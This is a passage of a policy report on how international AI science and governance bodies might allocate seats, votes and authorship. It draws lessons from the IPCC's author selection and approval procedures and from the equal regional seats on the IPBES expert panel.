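# Representation rules for international AI science and governance bodies: evidence from environmental institutions

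## Seats, votes and author selection: the basic rules

An international body on AI has to address some 190 countries, usually with a few dozen seats. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has 40 members, while the UN has 193. The technology comes mostly from two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea, which ranked third. These figures are rough, because the dataset is hand-picked and a model with authors in two countries can count for both, but no plausible correction would change the overall pattern. Allocating seats by where AI is developed would therefore leave nearly every country without one, while allocating them by geography would give most seats to countries that build no leading systems.

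Governments have so far mostly worked on AI governance in small groups. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, from the OECD's principles of 2019 to the Seoul declaration of 2024. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

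Environmental bodies have faced a version of this problem for more than thirty years. They handle it with representation rules, which are written rules on who sits in a body, how its members' votes count, or how it chooses who writes its reports.

A seat quota reserves a fixed number or share of places for a group of countries. The UN's biodiversity platform, IPBES, gives each of five world regions the same number of places on its expert panel. A voting threshold sets how much agreement a decision needs. Under the ozone treaty, a contested decision needs a majority of developing countries, a majority of industrialised countries and a larger majority overall. Author selection determines who writes a body's reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) picks its authors largely from government nominees.

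Seat quotas and voting thresholds interact. Suppose a board has 24 members, twelve from developed and twelve from developing countries, and all of them vote. The blocking minority is the smallest number of members whose opposition defeats a proposal.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 13 | 12 |
| Two-thirds majority | 16 | 9 |
| Four-fifths majority | 20 | 5 |
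| Double majority (overall and within each group) | 14, with at least 7 from each group | 6, all from one group |
| Consensus | No formal objection | 1 |

Under a simple majority, twelve seats protect a group only if all twelve members vote together, because one defector gives the other side a thirteenth vote and with it a majority. Under a double majority, half the group can block any decision. A group that cannot win more seats can therefore get much of what it wants from a higher voting threshold, and the effect of a seat quota is hard to judge without knowing the voting rule.

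### Assessing and deciding

Some bodies establish what the evidence supports, while others commit governments to something, such as a ban or a budget. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended keeping these jobs separate, with a scientific panel and a policy dialogue among governments. It compared the relationship between the two to that between the IPCC and the UN climate conference.

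A decision rule that works well in a body where governments make decisions can do damage in one that assesses evidence. Consensus suits government decisions because every government that must pay or comply has at least declined to object. If findings of fact also require consensus, one government can strike out a correct sentence because it dislikes the implications. A majority of 22 votes to 18 can settle a budget, but it cannot settle whether an AI system can help a novice make a pathogen. A reader who wants to know that is better served by a paragraph on where the experts disagree and why.

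Experts who serve in a personal capacity act as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. They are free to write things that ministers at home would dislike, but they make poor negotiators because nobody at home has promised to honour what they agree.

Existing bodies combine government and expert roles. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how this works in the IPCC and IPBES. Governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, which is the short version that officials read. Experts weigh the evidence and write the reports. This arrangement gets governments' attention but slows the work, and Oweke adds that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate politics has become more difficult.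 He thinks a body loses scientific credibility when governments are too involved, but that completely isolating it from them makes its findings irrelevant to their intended users.

### How countries end up in North or South

Every quota needs a list of who belongs to which group. "Global North" and "Global South" are shorthand for richer industrialised countries and developing ones, but neither term has a single official list. Bodies use one of several methods to divide countries into groups, and the method determines who competes with whom for a seat.

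The most common rule allocates seats by geography. UN members belong to five regional groups, which exist to spread seats fairly across the world, according to the UN guide *Groups of Member States*. The General Assembly began writing regional shares into its rules in 1957, when newly independent African and Asian states were pressing for seats. The table shows each group's size (from the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*), its share of world population, and the number of its members that had joined none of the Advisory Body's seven AI initiatives.

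| UN regional group | Members | Share of world population | Members in none of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 19% | 48 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 57% | 44 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 4% | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8% | 25 |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 12% | 0 |

Equal seats for each region give Eastern Europe, with 4% of the world's people, the same weight as Asia-Pacific, with 57%. Some countries also don't fit neatly into one group. The United States formally belongs to none and counts as Western Europe and Others only for elections. Türkiye takes part in two groups and stands for election in one. More seriously for AI, region is a poor guide to wealth or technical capacity. Japan, South Korea, Nepal and Tuvalu share the Asia-Pacific group, so a body could fill every Asia-Pacific seat from the group's richest members and still satisfy the rule.

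Treaty lists classify countries by level of development. The 1992 UN climate convention names the industrialised countries in an annex, and every other party counts as developing. Such a list is clear but goes out of date. Singapore, South Korea and Qatar are still outside the annex, long after they became rich, because countries are reluctant to take on the obligations that come with being listed.

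The third method is self-declaration. Members of the World Trade Organization declare themselves developing countries, and other members can contest their use of the resulting concessions. Countries also choose their negotiating blocs. The bloc of 134 that Oweke represented is about two-thirds of the UN's membership, enough to win any simple-majority vote if it votes together, which partly explains why richer countries ask for consensus or double majorities. China is hard to classify under any of these methods because it accounts for 30 of those 95 notable models but is grouped with developing countries in the climate convention.

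### Three tests

Whether a rule works depends on what people want from it. Governments and scholars have argued mostly about three criteria: legitimacy, expertise and output quality.

Legitimacy is the belief among governments and publics that a body has the right to do its work, together with the reasons that could justify the belief. Governments show what they believe by whether they nominate people, pay their contributions on time, cite the reports, file objections or walk out. Public belief is harder to observe. The Cambridge University Press chapter *theory of elite influence and popular legitimacy* argues that citizens know little about most international organisations and borrow their opinions from politicians and other prominent people. A poll that finds trust in a panel may therefore measure what national leaders have recently said about it. The reasons that could justify the belief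 need to be checked separately, for instance by asking whether the body followed its own published rules when it filled its seats.

Expertise is members' and authors' knowledge of the questions in front of them. Publication records measure it reasonably well in climate science but less well in AI. By Stanford HAI's count, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities produced one, and developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Much of the knowledge about the most capable systems is therefore held by people who cannot publish it and whose employers have a stake in the answers. Country rankings also depend on the measure used. China leads in AI publications and citations, the United States in notable models, and Switzerland and Singapore in AI researchers per head.

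Output quality covers how accurate, complete, timely and usable the reports or decisions are. Accuracy becomes clear later, from corrections and from how forecasts turn out. Readers can judge completeness by noting which regions and topics are missing. Timeliness is simple to measure. According to Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years and IPBES takes three, compared with one year for the UN's AI panel.

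All three tests are limited because voting rules were not assigned to treaties at random. The ozone treaty and the climate fund have different voting rules, but they also differ in subject, costs and the number of companies involved. A comparison between bodies therefore always mixes the effect of the voting rule with the effects of other differences.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Much of the later writing on scientific advice takes its vocabulary from a group of researchers at Harvard. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues asked why decision makers so often ignore sound research. They concluded that information needs three qualities to influence anyone, and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) presented the core of this answer to a wider scientific audience. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the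 reader faces and arrives in time. It is credible if the reader thinks it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if the reader thinks the process that produced it was fair and took the reader's concerns into account.

All three are perceptions, and they vary between audiences. Credibility is therefore distinct from expertise, as a panel can know a great deal without being believed, or have a reputation it hasn't earned. Most readers cannot check the science themselves, so they accept or dismiss a report partly on the basis of who took part and which organisation stood behind it.

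Cash and colleagues hold that each quality has a threshold, and that an effort can fail if it falls below any one of them. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s covered questions that interested its authors but not the governments it was meant for, which largely ignored it. Legitimacy became a problem for the early IPCC when participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

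Raising one quality can lower another. Including more participants to make the process fairer can make the science look politically biased, while separating scientists from officials protects credibility but can make the work less relevant. The qualities can also rise together. In the paper's most important example for seat quotas, adding developing-country scientists to an assessment run from the global North can bring in missing knowledge, prompt more relevant questions and give more people a sense of ownership.

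One partial solution is to involve a broad range of groups in choosing the questions and leave the answers to experts. The US National Assessment of climate change began with regional stakeholder groups that helped set the agenda, then narrowed to expert analysis. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions to study with a model of their aquifer, such as what would happen if pumping were capped, and federal scientists supplied the modelling and the peer review.

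The evidence for the framework is a literature review, a series of workshops and four comparative cases. The cases cover water, crop research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, which are quite different from the work of a UN panel on AI. The authors admit that they have no formula for the balance. And since the audience judges whether each quality is present, an analyst can explain almost any failure afterwards by finding one that was missing. The framework is more useful for identifying risks in a design than for predicting which design will succeed.

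### The case for representation and the case against quotas

The main arguments for representation concern knowledge and consent. A panel drawn from a few rich countries may not think to ask whether a model's safety training holds up in Hausa or Bengali, or what an automated welfare system does where half the records are on paper. Governments are also more likely to accept and act on findings that their own scientists helped to reach. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to both arguments when the AI panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, praising "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence argued that representation also makes governance more effective, because AI crosses borders and rules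 that cover only some countries invite a race to the bottom in the rest.

The case against regional quotas is that they can lower a panel's total expertise. If selectors score every candidate for expertise and choose the best forty, a panel with eight members from each of five regions cannot have a higher total score, because the selectors could have chosen that panel too. The two panels tie only if the top forty happen to split evenly across the regions. The thinner a region's nomination pool, the more the quota lowers the total score. A thin pool also shifts power to whoever makes the nominations. If a region with eight reserved seats nominates only nine people, the selectors have almost no choice, and governments can use the seats to reward loyal officials or keep out awkward scientists.

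Defenders of quotas can accept the arithmetic but argue that adding up members' scores does not measure a panel's knowledge. A tenth specialist in the same subfield adds less than the first person who knows how hospitals in Lagos buy software. Selectors without quotas also do not reliably choose the best forty candidates, because they choose people they have heard of, who tend to work at the same few universities. Critics reply that these points support a broad search but do not require a fixed number of seats for each region.

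Some of the disagreement is about design. Global Strategy Lab's *Design Options for Building an Effective Independent Panel on Evidence for Action* (2025), written for a planned UN panel on drug-resistant infections, favours quotas by region, gender and discipline. It would also let organisations other than governments nominate up to a third of the experts, which would reduce governments' control over who is considered. It warns that quotas may achieve little unless the body also pays for travel, time and training, because members who cannot afford to attend meetings will contribute little to the panel's report. How much expertise a body loses by using quotas therefore depends partly on how many qualified people each region has, who may nominate them, and whether anyone funds their participation, all of which vary between bodies.

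## The climate panel: choosing authors from government nominations

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess what researchers know about climate change. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments decide which reports they want, and volunteer scientists write them in cycles that last several years. The seventh cycle began in July 2023. Three working groups each produce one main report per cycle. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting climate change, known as mitigation.

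Participation by developing countries was a concern from the beginning. Slade, Pathak and colleagues report in *Back to basics for the IPCC* (2024) that Bert Bolin, the first chair, thought these countries would not trust assessments in which their own scientists had taken no part. All six worked in the offices that supported the sixth assessment's authors. Their account draws on direct experience of the process but gives few numbers.

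### From nomination to author list

Governments approve a report's outline, including its chapter headings, before anyone looks for authors. The IPCC secretariat then asks governments and observer organisations, such as UN agencies and research bodies, to nominate experts. Each government has a national focal point, often its environment ministry or weather service, which handles applications. Scientists can nominate themselves or a colleague, and the focal point decides which names to send on, as Tandon (2025) explains in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Some focal points forward nearly every application, while others run a national selection first.

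The IPCC bureau chooses the authors. Governments elect its members for one cycle and divide the seats by region, so the people who choose authors are themselves chosen under a kind of quota. Each working group has its own part of the bureau, led by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. With help from a technical support unit, they look for people who can cover each heading in the outline, compare publication and citation records, and then adjust the teams for balance. According to a letter from the IPCC, the three groups presented their lists for the seventh assessment to the full bureau on 2 July 2025. The full bureau can send a list back, as it did during the fifth assessment, when it asked Working Group I to improve the geographical balance of its authors.

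Competition for places has increased. The table covers coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters; lead authors, who write them; and review editors, who check that the writers respond to reviewers' comments. The figures for the seventh assessment come from the IPCC's August 2025 announcement.

| Assessment | Nominees | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 3,598 | 831 | 23% |
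| Sixth | 2,858 | 721 | 25% |
| Seventh | 3,771 | 664 | 18% |

The nomination pool is uneven in ways these totals don't show. When the IPCC surveyed focal points about the fourth assessment, more than 90% of those in developed countries had submitted names, compared with only half of those in developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states). Slade and colleagues report that many countries still nominate nobody and that others nominate no women. Scientists in developing countries told a 2010 review of the IPCC that some focal points did not know who the relevant experts were, or gave politics more weight than qualifications. Scientists whose governments are unhelpful can go through an observer organisation or apply from an institution abroad, but both routes are easier for people who already have international contacts.

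### A soft target

The written criteria are short. The call for the seventh assessment, reproduced in PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations*, asked that each chapter team "aim to reflect" a range of views and expertise, geographic representation, a mixture of newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and gender balance.

In 1993 governments amended the IPCC's procedures so that every chapter should have at least one lead author from a developing country. The current wording is that there should be at least one and "normally two or more". The words "should" and "normally" allow the bureau to appoint fewer, and the procedures set no penalty for doing so. The rule also does not reserve a place that would stay empty if no suitable candidate came forward. It is a non-binding target, unlike the fixed regional places on the expert panel of IPBES, the biodiversity platform.

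The rule also sets a low target. Two people are 13% of a 15-author chapter team, while developing countries now supply between two-fifths and half of all authors, depending on the measure. The written rule therefore cannot explain most of the present balance. Slade and colleagues describe an unwritten aim to split places equally between developed and developing countries, and a trust fund that pays developing-country authors' travel costs. Support units also search for people to fill gaps, and governments including Brazil, China and India have lobbied for more places while their research systems have grown. The rule can still prevent a working group from meeting an overall goal by placing all its African and Asian authors in the chapters on Africa and Asia.

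A flexible target for balance lets the bureau choose the best available specialist for a narrow chapter and correct the imbalance in other chapters. However, the result depends on who sits on the bureau and how hard they look for candidates. The IPCC publishes its criteria and the names of the people it selects, but outsiders cannot see how the bureau weighed the criteria, so a rejected candidate or an underrepresented country has little basis for challenging a decision.

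### Counting by workplace and by citizenship

Tandon counted more than 660 authors from 90 countries in the seventh assessment. Of these, 280 (42%) work at institutions in the global South, a record for a full assessment. When Tandon classified them by citizenship instead, the authors were split equally between North and South. Carbon Brief defines the North as North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, so South Korea and Singapore count as South.

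The two measures differ because some authors work outside their country of citizenship. The United Kingdom has the most authors of any country, with 59 at British institutions, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. A Kenyan at a London university counts for the North by workplace and for the South by citizenship. Nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship work outside India. Thirteen authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, one of them at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five are Saudi citizens. Across the whole assessment, the gap between 42% and 50% is a net difference of about 50 people.

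An author's workplace better indicates whether they have a well-stocked library, research assistants and time to write, while citizenship may better indicate whether a government will regard them as one of its own, and perhaps which problems they have seen at first hand. Slade and colleagues describe the bureau's difficulty in classifying people who move. It has to decide whether someone born in the South who has worked in the North for many years still represents their country of birth, and whether a northerner working in the South represents the South.

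The IPCC gives a third figure, 51%, for authors from developing countries and economies in transition. That category includes some European countries that Carbon Brief counts as North. The IPCC also counts 111 countries, while Carbon Brief counts 90. A government could truthfully claim that the South has reached parity or that it is still well short, depending on which source it cites.

Developing countries' share of IPCC authors has grown over the long term. Men from North America and Western Europe dominated the first assessment in 1990, when Working Group I had 35 authors from 12 countries. From the second assessment to the fifth, experts from developing countries averaged 28% of authors and review editors. On the IPCC's measure, which includes economies in transition, the share reached 44% in the sixth assessment and 51% in the seventh. Developing-country authors first formed a majority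 on an individual report in the sixth cycle, in the special report on land.

Poorer countries have gained much less. Countries that the World Bank classed as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14% of authors in the sixth assessment. In the seventh, Tandon counted about 70 authors in Africa, roughly one in ten, compared with more than 200 in Europe. Because the target is for "developing countries" as a group, the bureau can meet it mainly with authors from those with the strongest universities.

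The share of authors from the South also varies by working group. In the seventh assessment, it is largest in Working Group II and smallest in Working Group I. Working Group I relies on climate models that need expensive computers and large permanent teams, which few developing countries can afford. Working Group II assesses local impacts on farming, health and cities, where local knowledge is easier to recognise as expertise. But Working Group I has been catching up. Its share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 23% in the fifth assessment to 42% in the sixth.

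### Presence and influence

In *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (2021), Standring and Lidskog asked why the IPCC wants diversity. Drawing partly on interviews with people involved in its work, they distinguished a substantive motive (better knowledge) from an instrumental one (readier acceptance by governments). One contributor told them that "half a dozen white European men" could write a good report on climate change, but it would have a fraction of the impact.

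A balanced author list may be enough if the aim is acceptance, but if the aim is better knowledge, there must also be evidence that developing-country authors affect the text.

Authors from developing countries seem to have less influence than the author lists suggest. Coordinating lead authors have the most control over a chapter, because they divide up the work, edit the text and usually help to draft the summary for policymakers. The bureau tries to pair one from a developed country with one from a developing country or an economy in transition. In interviews, authors have said that the one from the developed country generally leads.

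The balance is also much worse in roles the bureau does not fill. Chapter teams recruit their own contributing authors, who supply passages, data or charts, and they often turn to colleagues. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011) found that 90% of contributing authors in the first four assessments came from industrialised countries. Reviewing is open to many more people than authorship, yet developing countries supplied only 13% of reviewers from the second assessment to the fifth, less than half their share of authors. These figures are only a rough guide to what author lists might look like if the bureau made no effort to balance them, because reviewing is unpaid work with little prestige, and scientists with heavy teaching loads may reasonably decline it.

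An author's nationality can also be a poor guide to the ideas they bring. Corbera and colleagues found in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016) that many of the fifth assessment's mitigation authors from the South belonged to academic networks centred on northern institutions. Training in these networks may have helped them do the work well, but selectors who use northern publication records to choose southern authors will tend to find people who already share their northern colleagues' methods.

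Assessments are also limited by which studies have been carried out and published. Overland and colleagues (2022) found that institutions in Europe and North America received 78% of funding for climate research on Africa between 1990 and 2020, while African institutions received 14.5%. Funders' priorities therefore determine much of what an African lead author can cite about Africa. A Reuters list of the thousand leading climate scientists, which relied heavily on publications and citations, included five people in Africa, four of them in South Africa.

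Then there are practical barriers, which Slade and colleagues describe in some detail:

- **Journal access.** The sixth assessment offered developing-country authors a UN library service, but they could not search it themselves. They had to send requests to librarians and wait, and the library lacked many of the papers. Some relied on northern co-authors to email them the articles they were supposed to assess.
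- **Money and travel.** The trust fund booked such long journeys that some people could not attend meetings at all. Slade and colleagues point out that a year's broadband and software could cost less than a single flight.
- **Language and connections.** Authors worked in English, across time zones, and in some countries without access to shared tools such as Google Docs.
- **Time.** Many southern universities did not release authors from their other duties for unpaid work that lasts several years.

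In a survey for the 2010 review, one coordinating lead author complained that half the lead authors on a fourth-assessment chapter were not competent, and blamed appointments made for political balance. A lead author from a developing country wrote that colleagues were welcoming but that the southern members, including the writer, were out of their depth. By contrast, an African scientist told Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) that she was as qualified and confident as her colleagues but "was never listened to".

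These are individual statements, so nobody can use them to calculate how much expertise the panel loses through its selection rules. They do suggest that an author who contributes little may lack knowledge, access to papers, or colleagues who listen. Stricter selection would help only with the first problem.

In the sixth assessment, the need for balance made it harder to remove authors who contributed little. These authors were a minority, and the working groups could ask them to do more or step down. But with only four author meetings in the whole process, time often ran out before the matter was resolved. Some bureau members also hesitated to remove anyone in case a government complained about representation. Inactive authors usually kept their places and their credit, while active colleagues did the extra work and other qualified applicants were left out. Slade and colleagues want the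 IPCC to tell authors at the start that it will ask those who cannot contribute to leave.

The seventh assessment includes a modest attempt to build up the pool of potential authors. *Global Climate Excellence*, from ICTP, an international physics institute in Trieste, announced that 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition would join as chapter scientists, who provide technical and coordination support. They gain experience and contacts while giving the chapters help that well-funded northern authors often get from paid assistants. However, chapter scientists are not normally listed as authors, even when they write substantial passages.

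### The dispute over emission scenarios

One argument about the sixth assessment concerns the quality of its output. Working Group III relied on a large collection of emission scenarios, which are model projections of how economies, energy use and emissions could develop. Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, who work at research institutes in India, examined more than 500 of these in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2024). In all of them, average income per head in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of Asia was still below the world average in 2050. Large gaps in energy use and consumption also remained. The three worry that governments treat such scenarios as a guide to what each region should do. If so, poorer regions would make deep emission cuts from a low starting point while richer ones went on using more energy per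 person.

Two features of the models help to explain the pattern. Modellers usually enter population and economic growth as assumptions, and most of these scenarios used a middle-of-the-road storyline in which poorer countries catch up slowly. The models then calculate the cheapest way to stay within a temperature limit. If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $40 in India and $120 in Germany, a model that minimises the world's total cost will place the cut in India first, regardless of how much either country has emitted in the past.

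Modellers answer that where a cut takes place and who pays for it are separate questions. Germany could pay India $60 to avoid the tonne, which would leave India $20 better off and save Germany half the cost of making the cut at home. The sixth assessment's chapter on pathways made this distinction, and the Working Group III summary included a caution that most scenarios made no explicit assumptions about global equity. Modellers also stress that they use scenarios to explore what follows from a set of assumptions, not to recommend those assumptions. In *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* (2022), Pachauri and colleagues, several of them modellers, calculated how regions would share the investment under different principles of fairness.

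This answers the complaint about costs better than the complaint about development. A payment can compensate India for cutting emissions, but it doesn't change a projection in which Indians still earn and consume far less than Europeans in 2050. Modellers could run more scenarios with faster growth in poorer countries, and the lack of such runs was a real gap in the evidence. The criticism is strongest on this gap, and it doesn't show any error in the models' calculations.

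Additional southern authors could have insisted on warnings and pointed out which futures were missing, but they could not have assessed scenarios that did not exist. A few modelling teams, mostly in Europe, the United States and Japan, had produced most of the existing scenarios. Filling the gap would have required funding teams in places such as Delhi and Nairobi years before the bureau chose its authors.

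### Line-by-line approval

Once the authors have finished, governments accept the full report as a whole but approve its summary for policymakers line by line. They adopted the procedures for this in 1999 and last amended them in 2013 (IPCC, 2018). At the approval session, delegates see each draft sentence on a screen and propose changes, and the chair moves on when nobody objects. Chapter authors attend and can reject wording that their evidence does not support. Smaller groups work on the most disputed passages.

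In practice, one government can hold up a sentence, although the IPCC's principles require only "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If governments cannot agree on a report, a government can have its differing view recorded. Procedural matters can be put to a vote under the rules of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. Governments have been very reluctant to use either option. Under some chemicals treaties, by contrast, governments do vote on contested decisions.

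Approval lets developing-country governments contest a report's text, a power that author selection cannot guarantee them. In the second assessment, a Working Group III chapter valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones, using an economic method based partly on what people can afford to pay to reduce risk. Developing-country governments objected and the approval stalled. Reviewers had criticised the figures earlier, but their comments had too little effect on the text. In 1999 the IPCC created the post of review editor to make sure authors dealt with such comments.

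Governments can also use this power to remove information that readers need. When they approved the Working Group III summary in 2014, they deleted charts that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, three of the report's authors, discusses the episode. Some developing countries feared that a category such as "upper-middle income" would become a basis for new obligations. The charts remained in the longer report, but most officials read only the summary.

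Government approval therefore makes the report more widely accepted but somewhat less complete. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later in the UN climate negotiations. Because the authors are present, governments can weaken or delete a finding more easily than they can insert a false one, which limits the damage to accuracy.

### The timetable of the seventh assessment

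Consensus has caused more trouble in the panel's own planning. In January 2024 governments agreed to publish the seventh assessment's final synthesis report in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three working group reports, according to Keating's *Q&A* for Carbon Brief (2026). The main issue is the second global stocktake, a review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement that will end at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Some governments want all three reports to be ready for it, while others want more time.

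Talks on the schedule failed in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. The Hangzhou session ran more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). By October 2026, the negotiators in Addis Ababa had four options. Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) describes them in a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the slower schedule.

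| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science report would appear in spring 2028 under every option. The dispute is over the timing of the impacts and mitigation reports, which bear more directly on what governments should pay for and which emissions they should cut.

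Both sides include developing countries, and both appeal to those countries' interests. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that the Alliance of Small Island States, the group of least developed countries and many developed countries want the reports by 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. India argues that a rushed schedule would prevent developing countries' scientists from taking part properly. Saudi Arabia says that small government teams could not handle overlapping reviews. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting quotes a climate envoy from a Pacific island state, who called the delay a "travesty" because island countries need the science to save lives.

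Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Russia have an obvious interest in keeping a new mitigation report out of the stocktake, but the argument about participation still has merit. Developing countries supply few reviewers, and Slade and colleagues, writing before the dispute hardened, warned that the sixth assessment had pushed authors to breaking point. Governments also require two eight-week review periods, which limits how fast the IPCC can produce a report. But a late report also hurts poor countries, since those with little climate research of their own have the fewest substitutes for it.

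Governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa, and Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the meeting. When they resumed online in December, they approved money for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, said the panel could continue its work only "under very difficult conditions".

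Skea had warned in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If that estimate is right, the governments that wanted more time have largely got it without persuading anyone, because consensus favours whichever side is content with no decision. A seat quota or a double majority divided between North and South would not obviously have helped the small island states, because some of their main opponents would have been in the same group.

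### The United States after its withdrawal order

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC on 7 January 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the panel among 35 organisations outside the UN and requires government departments to carry out the withdrawals "as soon as possible".

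The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit, so a government withdraws simply by ceasing to attend, nominate and pay. The United States had already begun to do this. In early 2025 it missed a plenary for the first time since the panel was founded, and it missed another that October. It made no financial contribution that year. NASA, the US space agency, also ended the contract for the support unit of Working Group III. Although the withdrawal order is dated, the exit therefore has no legal date, and a later administration could resume participation without reapplying.

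The loss of US funding matters because contributions to the panel are voluntary. The United States has provided about 30% of them over the panel's history, or some $67 million. That is more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor. When the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017, other countries made up the difference. This time, contributions from elsewhere were already falling when the US funding ended.

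The effect on authorship has been smaller. The US government nominated nobody for the seventh assessment, yet 55 authors work at American institutions, down from 74 at the start of the sixth assessment but still second only to the United Kingdom. Observer organisations and other channels nominated American scientists, a new alliance of universities raised money for their travel, and philanthropists helped. A country with many strong universities can evidently keep most of its authors even when its government nominates nobody. Scientists in a country with two or three universities and an unresponsive focal point have no comparable network.

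## The biodiversity platform: equal seats for five world regions

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for species and ecosystems roughly what the IPCC does for the climate. Governments founded it in 2012, and 153 had joined by February 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). The founders copied much of the IPCC's procedure, including line-by-line approval of summaries. They also created a panel of scientists to select the authors and gave each UN region the same number of seats on it.

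### Five seats per region

The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel has 25 members. It guides the scope of each assessment, oversees peer review and selects the authors, which can mean reading hundreds of applications. A separate bureau, with two members per region, handles administration.

IPBES (2025) set out the election procedure in a guidance note for governments. Member governments propose candidates. Each of the five UN regional groups then nominates five people, taking discipline and gender into account, and the plenary elects them by consensus unless it decides to vote. If a region cannot agree on its five, the plenary decides. Those elected serve for three years and can be re-elected once. Under the rules, they sit in a personal capacity and do not represent any region.

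Only governments can nominate candidates for the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel. The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, could therefore only advise interested scientists to contact a member country's national focal point (*Scientific Excellence Sought in Nominations for IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel*, 2025). Scientific bodies and other organisations can, however, join governments in nominating authors.

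Negotiators settled on the UN regions as a fallback. *IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise* (Montana and Borie, 2015) reports that early negotiators discussed regions based on biogeography, which would have suited the subject better, but could not agree on an alternative to the UN groups. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean together hold 15 of the 25 seats, so developing countries are likely to have a majority even though the rule does not refer to North or South.

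The rule doesn't determine how seats are distributed within a region. On the panel that left office in 2026, people working in Mexico held two of the five Latin American and Caribbean seats, and a professor in Tokyo held one of the Asia-Pacific seats.

### The panels of 2013 and 2015

Montana and Borie compared the interim panel of 2013 with its successor, which the plenary elected in January 2015. IPBES had promised balance by region, gender and discipline. It had also published the names of all the candidates, successful and unsuccessful, so Montana and Borie could see whom each region had to choose from.

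| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 89 | 87 |
| Women among candidates | 19 (21%) | 29 (33%) |
| Women selected | 7 (28%) | 9 (36%) |
| Social scientists and economists selected | 4 (16%) | 6 (24%) |
| Of these, from the two European groups | 3 | 6 |

Regional balance was perfect both times because the rule required it. Balance by discipline improved slightly, and only in the two European regions. In 2015, the Eastern Europe region and the Western Europe and Others region each chose three people from outside the natural sciences. All 15 members from the other three regions were natural scientists.

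Montana and Borie classified people by their most recent university training, which is a rough measure. An ecologist who had worked with fishing communities for twenty years would count as a natural scientist, and the 2013 panel relied on four people with this kind of background for its knowledge of Indigenous and local practices. Still, no plausible reclassification would make either panel balanced.

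The number of nominees also mattered. Eastern Europe nominated only six people in 2013, so its governments could do little more than decide whom to leave out. In 2015 it nominated 15.

Asia-Pacific governments could not agree on five names in 2013, so the region ended up with ten experts in two groups of five, each serving for a year. Governments cared a great deal about which part of the region each expert came from, even though members serve as individuals and their nationality is officially irrelevant. Five seats could give South Asia, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and the Pacific islands only one each. Rotation settled the dispute, but a fifth of the panel changed halfway through the two years, while IPBES was still writing its procedures.

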